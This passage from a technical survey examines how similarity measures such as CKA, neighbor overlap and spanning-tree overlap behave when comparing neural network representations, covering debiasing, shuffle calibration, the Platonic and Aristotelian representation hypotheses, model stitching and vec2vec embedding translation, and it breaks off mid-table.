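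The inflation comes from the diagonals of $K$ and $L$, which hold each input's inner product with itself. In a wide random layer these are about $d$, while the inner products of different inputs are only around $\sqrt{d}$. Both tables therefore have large diagonal entries and much smaller entries elsewhere, which raises their CKA score. This also happens when the representations really are similar to some degree. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) construct pairs of representations whose CKA would be, say, 0.25 with unlimited inputs, and prove that with a fixed number of inputs, the measured score approaches 1 as the layers get wider.

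Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so width alone doesn't determine their chance level. Shi and colleagues give an exact formula for the average CKA over all random pairings of the inputs:

$$\frac{\sqrt{r_X r_Y}}{n-1},\qquad r=\frac{(\sum_i\lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2},$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the amounts of variance along a layer's principal directions. The number $r$ is the layer's effective dimension, and it equals 50 if the variance is spread evenly over 50 directions. Two such layers have a chance level of about 0.05 on 1,024 inputs, even if they are 4,096 units wide. Layers of the same width can therefore have quite different chance levels.

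### Removing the diagonal

Debiased CKA leaves out the diagonals. It starts from inner products without centering and replaces the numerator with

$$H(K,L)=\frac{1}{n(n-3)}\left[\sum_{i\neq j}K_{ij}L_{ij}+\frac{S_KS_L}{(n-1)(n-2)}-\frac{2}{n-2}\sum_i k_i\,l_i\right],$$

where $k_i$ and $l_i$ are the sums of row $i$ without its diagonal entry, and $S_K$ and $S_L$ are the totals of those sums. The last two terms do the centering. Dividing by $\sqrt{H(K,K)\,H(L,L)}$ gives a score between −1 and 1. Shi and colleagues show that its average over random pairings is exactly zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.0014 for 1,024 inputs.

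Murphy and colleagues applied this correction when comparing the layers of two image classifiers with brain recordings from people viewing the same pictures. The brain scans (fMRI) covered 720 pictures, far fewer than the number of values per picture in many of the layers. Ordinary CKA with the primary visual cortex rose through the layers of both classifiers, but it rose almost as much when the researchers shuffled the brain data so that each picture's activations were paired with the response to a different picture. For magnetic recordings (MEG), ordinary CKA was the same with and without shuffling. Debiased CKA was about zero for all shuffled data. With the correct pairing, it showed a small positive similarity for fMRI and none for MEG.

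Ordinary CKA can rise even when representations are degraded. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) reports that adding random noise to a language model's representations raised their ordinary CKA with another model's, but not their debiased CKA.

The usual debiasing corrects for a small number of inputs but not for a small number of neurons. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) shows that the denominator stays biased when the recorded neurons are a small sample of a larger population. This is much less of a problem for artificial networks, where researchers can record every unit, than for brains, where they record only a tiny fraction of the cells.

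### The best of many layer pairs

Researchers often don't know which layers of two models should correspond, so they score every pair of layers and report the highest score. Two models with 32 layers each have 1,024 pairs, and the largest of 1,024 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean. For two models with 12 layers each, which have 144 pairs, it is about 2.6. Deeper models therefore get higher scores even if nothing in them matches. Gröger and colleagues show that the expected excess grows at most like $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of pairs. Adjacent layers of a real network resemble each other, so the search makes fewer independent comparisons than there are pairs, and the excess is smaller.

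Searching for the best-matching pair of layers may raise the chance score only slightly in absolute terms. With $k=10$ and 1,024 inputs, the neighbor overlap of unrelated layers has a standard deviation of about 0.001 if we treat the inputs as independent. Picking the best of 1,024 pairs then raises the chance score from 0.0098 to roughly 0.013. The search can inflate ordinary CKA more, because it tends to select layers with a high effective dimension and therefore a high chance level. Deeper models also tend to be wider, so inflation from searching more layers often occurs together with inflation from higher dimension.

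Debiased CKA removes the difference in chance levels between layers, but the highest of many scores that average zero is still above zero.

### Calibration by shuffling

Gröger and colleagues correct for width and layer selection at once by measuring what the whole procedure gives when the inputs are mismatched. Their calibration works with any similarity score:

1. Compute the score for every pair of layers and keep the highest. Call it $T$.
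2. Shuffle the inputs of one model, so that a photo of a dog might now go with the caption of a bridge. Use the same shuffle for all of that model's layers.
3. Recompute every layer pair's score on the shuffled data and again keep the highest, whichever pair it comes from.
4. Repeat with new shuffles. Gröger and colleagues recommend at least 200.
5. Sort the shuffled maxima together with $T$ and set a threshold $\tau$ near the top. For 200 shuffles and a 5% error rate, $\tau$ is the 191st of the 201 values, counting from the lowest.
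6. Report $(T-\tau)/(1-\tau)$, or zero if $T$ is below $\tau$.

This works because, if the models are unrelated, the true pairing is one more random pairing. $T$ is equally likely to take any place in the sorted list, so it exceeds $\tau$ at most 5% of the time. Using one shuffle for all layers preserves the resemblance between a model's own layers, so the shuffled maxima reflect the real number of independent comparisons. Calibrating each layer pair separately and then taking the maximum doesn't work, because the correction doesn't account for choosing the largest score. In Gröger and colleagues' simulations with random layers, scores calibrated separately still rose with depth. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) uses the same procedure as here, including the shared shuffle and the maximum recomputed after each shuffle.

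Rescaling makes scores comparable across models of different sizes. Suppose a narrow pair of models has a raw CKA of 0.60 and a threshold of 0.50, while a wide pair has a raw CKA of 0.84 and a threshold of 0.80. Each raw score is a fifth of the way from its threshold to a perfect score of 1, so both pairs get a rescaled score of 0.2.

In tests on independent random data, the calibrated scores stayed at zero for every width, and the false alarm rate stayed at or below 5%. For single pairs of layers, calibrated CKA closely matched debiased CKA. In vision and language models, CKA largely stopped increasing with model size after calibration, but neighbor overlap still increased.

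Shi and colleagues point out that calibrating a maximum can itself create or remove such a trend. The threshold tends to follow the layer pair with the highest chance level, which may not be the best-matching pair. For example, a small model might have a best CKA of 0.50 and a highest chance level of 0.20, which gives a calibrated score of about 0.38. A larger model might have a best CKA of 0.55, but another of its layers has a very high effective dimension and a chance level of 0.40. The calibrated score then drops to 0.25, although the best match improved and the matching layers need not have become more random. Neighbor overlap and debiased CKA largely avoid this problem because their chance level is the same for every layer pair. Another option is to choose the layers in advance, but with ordinary CKA even a fixed layer's chance level can grow with model size.

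### Agreement that survives shuffling

Shuffling tests whether the models are related at all, so even a very weak relationship can pass. Suppose 1,024 images fall into eight equal categories, and two networks separate the categories but arrange the images within each one at random. An image's ten nearest neighbors then come from the 127 other images in its category, so the expected overlap is 10/127, or 0.079. That is eight times the chance level, even though the networks share nothing beyond the categories. CKA can be far more misleading, because it is close to 1, even after calibration, if the categories form tight, equally spaced clusters.

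A researcher can check for this by shuffling images only within their categories. In the example, the shuffled overlap would also average 0.079, so the observed overlap would be no higher than chance. Gröger and colleagues recommend this restricted shuffling whenever the inputs come in groups, because free shuffling is valid only if any input could equally well have been paired with any other.

Inputs recorded over time violate that assumption too. *The Platonic Brain* (2026) compares networks trained on EEG, the electrical activity measured at the scalp, using successive windows of a recording. Neighboring windows are alike, and two unrelated signals that drift slowly can easily appear to move together. Shuffling the windows freely destroys the drift, so it sets the threshold too low. The paper instead shifts one model's whole sequence by some number of windows and moves the windows that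 fall off the end to the front. This breaks the true pairing but keeps almost all of the order in time. With $n$ windows there are only $n-1$ such shifts, so the paper can compute the similarity for every one.

Shuffling the test images doesn't show why two models agree. They may agree because they learned from the same photographs or because both learned something about the world. Shuffling breaks either kind of agreement, so the calibrated score is high in both cases. To tell these causes apart, researchers need to compare models trained on different data. Calibration also doesn't remove agreement due to architecture, so they still need the untrained baseline.

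### Changing CKA without changing the network

CKA can also change a great deal while a network's behavior stays almost the same. In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) further trained a small image classifier with 85.9% accuracy to keep its original outputs while moving the CKA between its own layers toward a chosen target. Accuracy was 85.5% after they raised CKA between all layers and 85.4% after they lowered it. They also made the chart of CKA between layers resemble a Christmas tree or a sword, with accuracy falling by less than one percentage point.

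The main way to manipulate CKA is to move some of the inputs far in one direction, as with the truck at position 100. Davari and colleagues prove that moving any subset of the inputs far enough brings the CKA between the original and altered layers to a fixed limit, which is usually low. The move doesn't affect the next layer if that layer's weights are at right angles to it. In one test, they shifted some of a classifier's representations without crossing any boundary between classes. CKA fell to almost zero, although one linear classifier could still sort both versions with over 90% accuracy. In another, moving a single image out of tens of thousands greatly reduced CKA, though the image had to move very far. They also found that a network trained to have high CKA between its layers had displaced a group of images from one class, although nobody had specified how to reach that target.

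These manipulations are deliberate, and Davari and colleagues say many applications may never encounter them. But they also cite a case that arises without manipulation, in which a few dominant inputs cause the high CKA between the later layers of very large networks.

Two networks can also get a low similarity score when they share the same solution. In *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Qian and Pehlevan (2025) wanted to train networks to solve a task in a new way by penalizing similarity to a network that had already solved it. They avoided CKA because a network could keep the old solution in some of its dimensions and fill the rest with strong activity unrelated to the task, which can bring CKA arbitrarily close to zero. Neighbor overlap has the same weakness, since the unrelated activity would also determine which inputs are near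 each other. They instead penalized how well a linear map could predict the old network's activity from the new one's. That score stays high as long as the new network still contains the old solution, no matter how much other activity it has.

Debiasing corrects only the chance level, so it doesn't help when an outlier or a large amount of irrelevant activity affects the score. Both change the distances between inputs, and CKA measures the changed distances correctly. CKA doesn't show whether those distances matter to the network's computation, but researchers can test this by passing one network's activations to another and seeing whether the second network still works.

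## Similarity surveys of vision and language models

Huh and colleagues based the Platonic Representation Hypothesis mainly on two surveys of neighbor overlap, one among vision models and one between vision and language models. More capable models scored higher in both surveys, but scores between vision and language models reached only 0.16 out of 1. In 2026, four research groups used the same 1,024 captioned images but came to different conclusions about what such scores show.

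### The original surveys

The vision survey covered 78 models. To measure each model's competence, Huh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on its representations for 19 image tasks. They counted a task as solved if the model reached at least 80% of the best performance among the 78. They grouped the models by how many tasks they solved and measured the overlap within each group at $k=10$, using 1,000 photos of places. Models in the more competent groups were more alike.

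The groups probably differed in more than competence. Sixty of the 78 models were ResNets, an older design, and each was trained on a single collection of images, many of them synthetic. Another 17 were vision transformers trained on photographs. If the transformers filled the most competent groups, as seems likely, the models in those groups also shared a design and had similar training data.

For the second survey, the researchers used 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions. They gave the images to the vision model and the captions to the language model, then compared every pair of layers and kept the best score.

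The language models came from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families. Models that predicted web text better overlapped more with the vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. Overlap was highest for CLIP, a vision model that learns from images paired with text, and fell after further training on image labels.

A score of 0.16 means that two models share an average of 1.6 of every ten neighbors, compared with about 0.1 of every ten by chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or a sign of major differences. Some of it may come from the captions, which leave out most of what is in a picture. When the researchers had a language model summarize detailed captions to various lengths, the longer summaries gave a higher overlap.

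The trend also depended on how they measured similarity. They first tried CKA and found only a very weak trend, even among models of the same kind. They then switched to comparing nearest neighbors, because the exact similarity between unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter. For the language models, they averaged the representations of all the words in a caption, because the last word's alone gave no strong signal. These choices are defensible, but the hypothesis predicts a shared statistical model, which in their idealized case would fix every distance, and neighbor overlap ignores most distances.

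### The Aristotelian revision

Gröger and colleagues repeated the second survey with 204 pairs of vision and language models. They calibrated the best score over all layers by shuffling the captions, and correlated each measure with the capability of the language model. Calibration cut this correlation from 0.86 to 0.45 for linear CKA and from 0.89 to 0.39 for Procrustes distance, which measures how far apart two sets of points remain after the best rotation. The correlation stayed near 0.85 for neighbor overlap.

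Gröger and colleagues also tried a version of CKA that responds only to short distances, and after calibration it showed no alignment. The models seemed to place the same inputs near each other, but at different distances. They therefore proposed the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that networks converge only on local neighborhood relationships. The name refers to Aristotle's interest in relations between things, in contrast to Plato's ideal forms.

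They call this a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis. Two models with identical geometry must have identical neighbors, so the Platonic hypothesis implies the Aristotelian one, but not vice versa. According to *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* (2026), a news article from the Swiss institute EPFL, where part of the team works, they contacted Huh's group before publishing and found the response "very constructive".

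After calibration, capability still had a correlation of 0.45 with CKA and accounted for about 20% of its variation, down from about 74%. The drop does little to weaken the original survey, which relied on neighbor overlap because CKA had shown so little. It matters more for the hypothesis itself, since models that converge on a single geometry should also converge on the same distances.

The same pattern appeared when videos replaced the images. Calibrated CKA showed no trend with the language model's capability. Neighbor overlap showed one only for the two largest of the four video models, which suggests that a weak video model can limit agreement however good the language model is.

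### Neighbors in a larger collection

The original surveys used fairly broad neighborhoods of about 1% of the images. EPFL illustrates local agreement with cars lying near other cars and animals near other animals. Two models could agree on that and still disagree about which cars are most alike.

In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues looked for finer agreement by enlarging the collection. They used the same 1,024 Wikipedia images as queries but drew neighbors from up to 15 million captioned images. They mainly compared OpenLLaMA with DINOv2, a vision model trained without labels. As the collection grew, the overlap fell from 0.135 to 0.008 at $k=10$ and from 0.058 to 0.001 at $k=1$. When they kept $k$ at 1% of the collection, the overlap stayed about the same.

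A small example shows how this can happen. Take eight captioned photos: a taxi and an ambulance, each from the front and from the side, and a poodle and a beagle, each sitting and running. Both models describe a photo by its category, its pose and its kind, on three perpendicular axes. In both, vehicles and dogs are 10 apart along the category axis. In the vision model, the two poses are 2 apart and the two kinds are 1 apart. The language model has these the other way around. The distances from the front view of the taxi are then:

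| Photo | Vision model | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Ambulance, front | 1 | 2 |
| Taxi, side | 2 | 1 |
| Ambulance, side | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Any dog | 10 or more | 10 or more |

In a collection of just four of the photos (the taxi from the front, the ambulance from the side, the sitting poodle and the running beagle), each photo has only one companion from its own category. That companion is its nearest neighbor in both models, so the overlap at $k=1$ is 1. When the other four photos are added, the nearest neighbor of the taxi's front view becomes the front view of the ambulance in the vision model and the side view of the taxi in the language model. The models differ in the same way on every photo, so the overlap drops to 0, although neither model has changed. Doubling $k$ to match the doubled collection brings the overlap back to 1, because each photo has the same two nearest neighbors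 in both models, in opposite order.

CKA for the eight photos is 0.999 because the gap between vehicles and dogs dominates the score. A global score can therefore be nearly perfect even when every photo's nearest neighbor differs between the models.

The overlap between real models doesn't have to fall as the collection grows. Koepke and colleagues ran the same test on two OpenLLaMA language models, with 3 and 13 billion parameters, and the overlap at $k=1$ stayed between 0.59 and 0.62 as the collection grew to a million images. The overlap fell by at most half for pairs of vision models, but about fiftyfold between vision and language models. The vision-language overlap still fell when the researchers used larger models, chose the best layers again for each collection size, or gave every image a new caption of about 500 words, though the new captions did raise it. Many of the matches that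 remained at the largest sizes were near-duplicate images that the researchers had failed to remove.

They then turned to ImageNet, whose labels let them separate agreement between classes from agreement within them. One of their measures, representational similarity analysis (RSA), ranks all pairs of inputs by distance in each model and correlates the two rankings. Agreement between vision and language models was 83–92% of the agreement between two vision models under CKA, but only 51–58% under RSA. RSA between vision and language models was 0.75 when they kept only the three directions with the most variance in each model, and 0.55 with all directions. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models lost almost no agreement in the same test. The lower-variance directions therefore hold information that models of one kind share with each other but not with models of the other kind.

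Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models agree on coarse structure but organize fine detail differently. Some of their results suggest that the models also agree quite a lot about which members of a class are alike. Within single ImageNet classes, RSA between vision and language models reached 77–85% of the benchmark. Between class averages, it was 0.79, about 84% of the 0.94 for the least similar pair of vision models. The complete split in the taxi example is therefore an extreme case.

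### Newer language models

The Platonic hypothesis predicts that agreement will keep rising as models improve. Huh and colleagues found that language models that overlapped more with DINOv2 also did better on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion, and on GSM8K, a set of math word problems. Koepke and colleagues checked whether this pattern held for newer models by testing 55 language models on the original 1,024 images.

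The researchers fitted a line relating capability to overlap in the models from the original survey, then used it to predict the overlap of the newer models. Its accuracy depended on the benchmark used to measure capability. The line explained 30% of the variation among the newer models with HellaSwag and 49% with prediction of Wikipedia text. With four tests of science, math, general knowledge and logic, its predictions were worse than guessing the newer models' average overlap. Leaving out models with extra training to follow instructions or to reason did not improve the predictions, and neither did switching to larger versions of DINOv2. The researchers did not try improving the vision and language models together.

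The captions may be part of the reason. The original Wikipedia captions are short and noisy, and Koepke and colleagues found that they lowered agreement even between language models. If a caption barely describes the image, a better language model may not agree much more with vision models. With machine-written captions for the same images, calibrated CKA between vision and language rose from 0.66 to 0.82 as the captions got longer, with little further gain beyond about 250 words. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) reports that the trend with capability continues in newer language models, as long as the captions are clean and informative enough. The leveling off on the original captions is therefore weak evidence that convergence has stopped.

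Factors other than capability can also raise agreement. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) studies joint-embedding predictive architectures, networks that learn by predicting the representation of one view of an input from another. One such text encoder, with 109 million parameters, agreed with vision models more closely than language models 660 times its size did. This suggests that agreement doesn't simply reflect how much a model knows about the world, that the training objective can matter more than scale, and that ordinary next-word prediction is an inefficient way to produce agreement with vision.

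### Relations and distances

Gröger and colleagues compared neighbor overlap, a local measure of relations, with global measures that depend on distances. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues) points out that neighbor overlap might survive calibration either because it is local or because it ignores distances. Separating these explanations also requires a global measure that ignores distances and a local one that depends on them.

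For the global measure, they used minimum spanning trees. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the smallest total length that connects all the inputs, directly or through one another. For $n$ inputs, it has $n-1$ links. In the earlier example of five inputs on a line, network A's tree is a chain from cat to dog to horse to car to truck. The score is the share of links that appear in both models' trees, regardless of their lengths.

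They used the same 204 pairs of models and the same calibration. Every pair shared significantly more links than expected by chance, and the share of common links generally grew with model size, as neighbor overlap did. The two scores ranked the pairs almost identically, with a correlation of 0.968. From these results, You and colleagues concluded that the models' relations converge globally as well as locally.

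To bring distances back in, they gave each shared neighbor or link a weight that depends on how well the two models agree on its length. If the lengths in the two models are $d_A$ and $d_B$, after putting both on a common scale, the weight is

$$e^{-|\log d_A-\log d_B|/\tau},$$

where a smaller $\tau$ makes the test stricter. A 10% difference in length gives a weight of 0.91 at $\tau=1$, 0.39 at $\tau=0.1$ and less than 0.0001 at $\tau=0.01$. The average scores, as a percentage of the scores without weights, were:

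| Strictness | Neighbor overlap | Spanning-tree overlap |
|---|---|---|
| $\tau=1$ | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| $\tau=0.1$ | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| $\tau=0.01$ | 5.8% | 5.5% |

Some drop is inevitable, because every mismatch lowers the weight. You and colleagues emphasize the trend with model size more, which flattened as the test became stricter. Since the local and global scores fell at almost the same rate, they argue that the difference between relations and distances matters more than the one between local and global.

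Two models may disagree only fairly mildly about distances to the neighbors they share, though these are a small minority of neighbors. If all those distances differed by 10–17%, the neighbor scores at the two looser settings would be about the same as they were. This calculation is rough because the researchers picked the best layers separately at each setting.

### Ordering the measures

Shi and colleagues reply to all three of these studies. They argue that the studies reached different conclusions about the same models partly because they tested different kinds of agreement, and they order these by how much each one demands:

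| What must match | Measure that tests it |
|---|---|
| All distances, up to one overall scale | CKA |
| The order of all distances, from shortest to longest | RSA |
| The links of the spanning tree | Spanning-tree overlap |
| Each input's $k$ nearest neighbors | Neighbor overlap |

If the distances in two representations match, so does their order, and if the order matches, so do the tree and the neighbors. Two representations can have the same tree but different neighbors, or the same neighbors but different trees. The full Platonic claim concerns the strongest of these matches, the match on distances, but its main evidence comes from the weakest level. These guarantees hold only for perfect matches. In the taxi example, CKA was 0.999 but the nearest-neighbor overlap at $k=1$ was 0.

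Vision and language models differ in which distances are longer, as well as in the distances themselves. Shi and colleagues fitted a curve from one model's distances to the other's for 136 pairs of vision and language models. Allowing any increasing curve instead of a straight line explained only about 0.1% more of the mismatch. This is evidence against the simple explanation that the Aristotelian pattern arises because models share the order of all distances but not their values, as the idealized InfoNCE and spectral learners do.

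Shi and colleagues tested four families of language models to see how much calibrating a maximum over layers can affect a trend. They measured the trend as the rank correlation between model size and CKA, averaged over 17 vision models.

| Family | Parameters | Trend before calibration | Trend after |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.56–7.1 billion | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| OpenLLaMA | 3–13 billion | 0.88 | 0.18 |
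| LLaMA-1 | 7–30 billion | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| Pythia | 0.07–6.9 billion | 0.93 | 0.89 |

In the first three families, the highest chance level grew at least as fast as raw CKA, and the trend vanished or reversed. In Pythia, raw CKA grew about four times as fast as the threshold, and the trend survived. In comparisons of fixed layers, in the middle or at the end of each network, calibration did not reverse the trend in any family. The calibration procedure could therefore explain why the CKA trend disappeared.

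This leaves open whether global geometry is converging. The OpenLLaMA and LLaMA-1 families had three models each, and three models fall in perfect order of size by chance one time in six. Some of Shi and colleagues' predictions also failed. They expected calibration to weaken the trend in Pythia, but it didn't. They also expected the trend in LLaMA-1 to survive if they calibrated each pair of layers before picking the best pair, but it still reversed, to −0.88. The order of calibration and selection therefore can't fully explain the reversal.

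**Collection size.** Shi and colleagues also measured neighbor overlap in collections of 256 to 16,384 captioned photos from COCO, another image dataset. At $k=10$, the median overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 in the smallest collection to 0.0085 in the largest, or by about 33% with each doubling. Each doubling reduced overlap by 14% for pairs of vision models and by 1% for Pythia models trained from different seeds, while chance overlap halves with each doubling. When they kept $k$ at a fixed share of the collection, the results for $k=10$ and $k=100$ were within 4% of each other.

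They conclude that overlap falls at least partly because the comparison is finer. Koepke and colleagues would not dispute this, because they enlarged the collection to test finer agreement. The two groups differ mostly in emphasis. A larger collection makes the test harder, and a vision model paired with a language model does much worse on the harder test than two models of the same kind do.

**Spanning trees.** Every minimum spanning tree links each input to its nearest neighbor. If a tree left out one of these links, adding it would create a loop, and removing the input's other, longer link in that loop would leave a tree shorter than the original. In network A, every link except the one from horse to car joins an input to its nearest neighbor, which accounts for three of the four links.

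In the models that Shi and colleagues tested, such links made up about 85% of each tree and about 88% of the links that two models shared. This probably explains why spanning-tree overlap and neighbor overlap ranked the models almost identically. The remaining links, which connect separate clusters, are better evidence of global structure. In at least 93% of model pairs, the two models shared more of these links than expected by chance, but the number they shared did not clearly grow with model size. The spanning trees therefore provide evidence of some global agreement between models, but little evidence of global convergence.

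### What depends on the measure

All of these researchers can accept that separately trained vision and language models agree about captioned images far more than chance predicts, and that the agreement is strongest for broad distinctions. They can also accept that two models of the same kind agree much more than a vision model and a language model do. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* reports the same gap, but also finds that separately trained vision and language models can agree more than models trained to match images with text, so a low score doesn't always mean that two models are unusually far apart.

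The Platonic hypothesis is about where models are heading, so it depends more on the trend than on current scores, and the trend is less secure. At $k=10$, the trend is clear with 1,024 images and disappears with a million, but it returns if $k$ grows with the collection. Even with 1,024 images, it can depend on how researchers prepare the data. Huh and colleagues capped extreme activations before comparing models, because transformers often have a few that would distort the distances. When Shi and colleagues skipped this step for the middle layers of BLOOMZ, the trend in neighbor overlap went from 0.84 to −0.92, meaning larger models agreed *less* with vision models, and the trend in CKA went from 0.70 to −1.00. This is a single family, and capping is sensible, but it affects even the measure that survived calibration.

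Whether the models share distances may also depend on what researchers compare. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) compares directions inside the models instead of their responses to images and captions. For each word, it finds the direction that most increases a language model's tendency to produce that word, and does the same for the classes of an image classifier. The sets of directions from vision and language models mostly match after a rotation. A rotation preserves distances, so this match is closer to a shared geometry than anything in the surveys of captioned images. But the directions concern how models produce words and labels, and two models could have matching directions while arranging photos and captions differently.

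## Translating and swapping representations between models

Similarity scores compare how networks arrange their representations, but they don't show whether a network uses that arrangement. Putting one network's activations into another is a more direct test. If the receiving network still works, the two representations are interchangeable in at least one sense.

Similarity scores and representation swaps can give different results. For example, activity unrelated to the task can lower CKA even when the receiving network doesn't use it. A score can also miss a small change that ruins a network's accuracy. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) cites benchmarks in which similarity scores failed in both ways.

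One network's activations usually have to be converted before another network can use them. If ticket network B received network A's hidden activations for two adults and one child, (2, 1), it would output a price of 5 instead of 7. The matrix $R$ from that example converts them to (3, 1), which gives the right price. Much of the dispute about swapping experiments is over how flexible this conversion should be.

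### Model stitching

Lenc and Vedaldi proposed model stitching in 2015, and found that some early layers of a network trained on Places were compatible with AlexNet. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, developed it into a general test. They join the early layers of one trained network, the sender, to the later layers of another, the receiver. Both networks stay frozen, and only a small connecting layer, the stitch, learns. In image networks the stitch is typically a linear map applied separately at each position in the image. If $A_{\le\ell}$ is the sender up to layer $\ell$, $B_{>\ell}$ is the rest of the receiver and $s$ is the stitch, the stitching penalty is

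$$\min_s\ \mathcal{L}(B_{>\ell}\circ s\circ A_{\le\ell})-\mathcal{L}(B),$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the error on the task. A penalty of three percentage points means that replacing the receiver's early layers costs three points of accuracy, which is easier to interpret than a CKA of 0.8.

Bansal and colleagues tested whether successful networks learn similar internal representations or each learn different ones. Their results favored similarity. Copies of an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 from different seeds could be stitched at every layer with at most about three points of extra error. Stitching ImageNet networks trained with and without human labels added at most about five points, although the CKA between such networks ranged from 0.35 to 0.9. A sender trained on more data could also improve a weaker receiver. CKA can't show this because it gives the same score in both directions.

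A powerful enough stitch could learn the task by itself, even if the sender provided nothing useful. Bansal and colleagues checked for this by also using an untrained sender. The penalty was high, especially at later layers, so the stitch wasn't solving the task from scratch.

*Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) shows that kernel alignment, the family of similarity scores that includes CKA, can bound the error after stitching. High similarity can therefore imply that stitching will work, but stitching can also work without high similarity, because the stitch can discard irrelevant activity.

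### When the stitch does the work

Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) gave an early warning about stitching in *Model Stitching*. They found that it could reach high accuracy even when the sender's layer came much later in its network than the receiver's layer did, although the receiver would normally get much less processed activations there. They suspected that the stitch had found different activations that led to the same answers, instead of reproducing the ones the receiver normally gets.

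Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, tested stitching with networks that they knew relied on different information. They placed handwritten digits on colored backgrounds and trained one network to recognize the color while the digits varied at random, and another to recognize the digit while the colors varied at random. They then trained stitches on images where each digit always had the same color, so that both networks could do the task. The color network could be stitched into the digit network at every layer, and the combination was more accurate than the digit network alone.

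To rule out the possibility that information about shape had leaked through the color network, Smith and colleagues trained a sender on plain patches of color and stitched it into a network trained on gray digits, again using only color patches. The digit network was 99.0% accurate on digits, and the stitched network was 100% accurate on colors. Even random noise worked if it came in clusters, one for each class. When stitched into the later layers of an ImageNet classifier, clustered noise was classified with 100% accuracy, compared with 76% for the classifier on real photos.

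Linear algebra helps explain these results. If ten cluster centers are linearly independent, some matrix can send them to any ten places. A stitch trained on labels can therefore send the red cluster to where the receiver puts zeros and the green cluster to where it puts ones. Smith and colleagues also think clustering is the main cause, and accuracy dropped when they made the noise clusters more diffuse. Comparing against an untrained sender doesn't rule out this problem, because a well-trained sender can form clean clusters using the wrong information.

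Stitching sometimes failed: clustered noise stayed below 5% in the first two positions that Smith and colleagues tried in the ImageNet classifier. But failures are hard to interpret too, since a suitable linear map may exist even if training doesn't find it. In some of the most striking successes, the stitch learned a different task from the receiver's, which is not the usual procedure. The experiment with matching digits and colors followed the usual procedure, and it is enough to show that two networks can be stitched together without relying on the same information.

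In *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025) argue that training the stitch to produce the right final answers is too lenient, while training it to reproduce the receiver's activations is too strict, because it penalizes differences that would not affect the receiver's output. They try to fix this by changing the training images. For each photo, they start from random noise and adjust it until it produces almost the same activations in the sender as the photo does. They then train the stitch to match the receiver's responses to these artificial images, and test it on ordinary ones.

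If the sender relies on color, for example, the artificial version of a red zero may be red without containing a readable digit. A receiver that relies on shape won't treat it as a zero, so the stitch learns the wrong correspondence and fails on real images. The method gave much lower similarity for networks that relied on different cues. It also showed that networks trained to resist adversarial perturbations, small changes designed to cause errors, have less in common with ordinary networks than earlier stitching results suggested. The experiments used small image classifiers, so it is unclear how well the method works for language models.

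### Translation without matching texts

A conversion trained without labels or matching inputs has much less opportunity to make up for structure the models don't share. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, trained such a conversion, vec2vec, for text encoders. A text encoder turns a passage into a single vector, its embedding, and places passages with similar meanings close together. They used embeddings of one set of passages from one encoder and embeddings of a completely different set from another. They conjecture that encoders with the same objective and modality share enough structure for a translation to be learned from such data, and call this the Strong Platonic Representation Hypothesis.

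In vec2vec, each encoder has an input adapter, a small network that converts its embeddings to a common form, and an output adapter that converts them back. A shared network $T$ sits in between. Translating from encoder 1 to encoder 2 means applying

$$F_1=B_2\circ T\circ A_1,$$

where $A_1$ is the input adapter of encoder 1 and $B_2$ is the output adapter of encoder 2. Training combines four requirements:

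- **Adversarial loss.** Another network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish translated embeddings from real ones, and the translator learns to make this impossible. A further discriminator does the same for the common form.
- **Reconstruction.** An embedding that goes into the common form and back to its own encoder should come out unchanged.
- **Cycle consistency.** An embedding translated to the other encoder and back should also come out unchanged.
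- **Preservation of similarities.** Translation should keep the relationships between pairs of texts.

The adversarial loss makes the translated embeddings match the other encoder's embeddings as a group, but individual texts could still end up in the wrong places. The translator might put recipes where the other encoder puts contracts, and vice versa. Cycle consistency doesn't rule this out, since the return translation could swap them back. Preserving the similarities between texts helps, because recipes and contracts probably differ in how similar they are to other texts. For one pair of encoders, vec2vec matched 91% of texts correctly, but almost none when Jha and colleagues removed either the similarity requirement, cycle consistency or the discriminator for the common form.

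Each translator was trained on a million passages per encoder from Natural Questions, a collection of search queries and Wikipedia answers. A translated embedding of a new passage counted as correct if it was closer to the target encoder's embedding of that passage than to any of 8,191 others. The share correct, or top-1 accuracy, ranged from 0.82 to 1.00 across 20 directions of translation among five encoders. Random guessing would give about 0.0001.

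Three of the five encoders were built on BERT, and for these, even untranslated embeddings matched almost perfectly. Networks trained from separate random starting points would not normally share coordinates like this, so the three probably inherited much of their structure from the same pretrained weights. Six of the 20 directions are therefore little evidence of convergence. The other 14 are much better evidence, as the top-1 accuracies show:

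| Encoders | Wikipedia text, translated | Wikipedia text, untranslated | Medical records, translated | Medical records, untranslated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both built on BERT (6 directions) | 0.99–1.00 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.46–1.00 | 0.59–1.00 |
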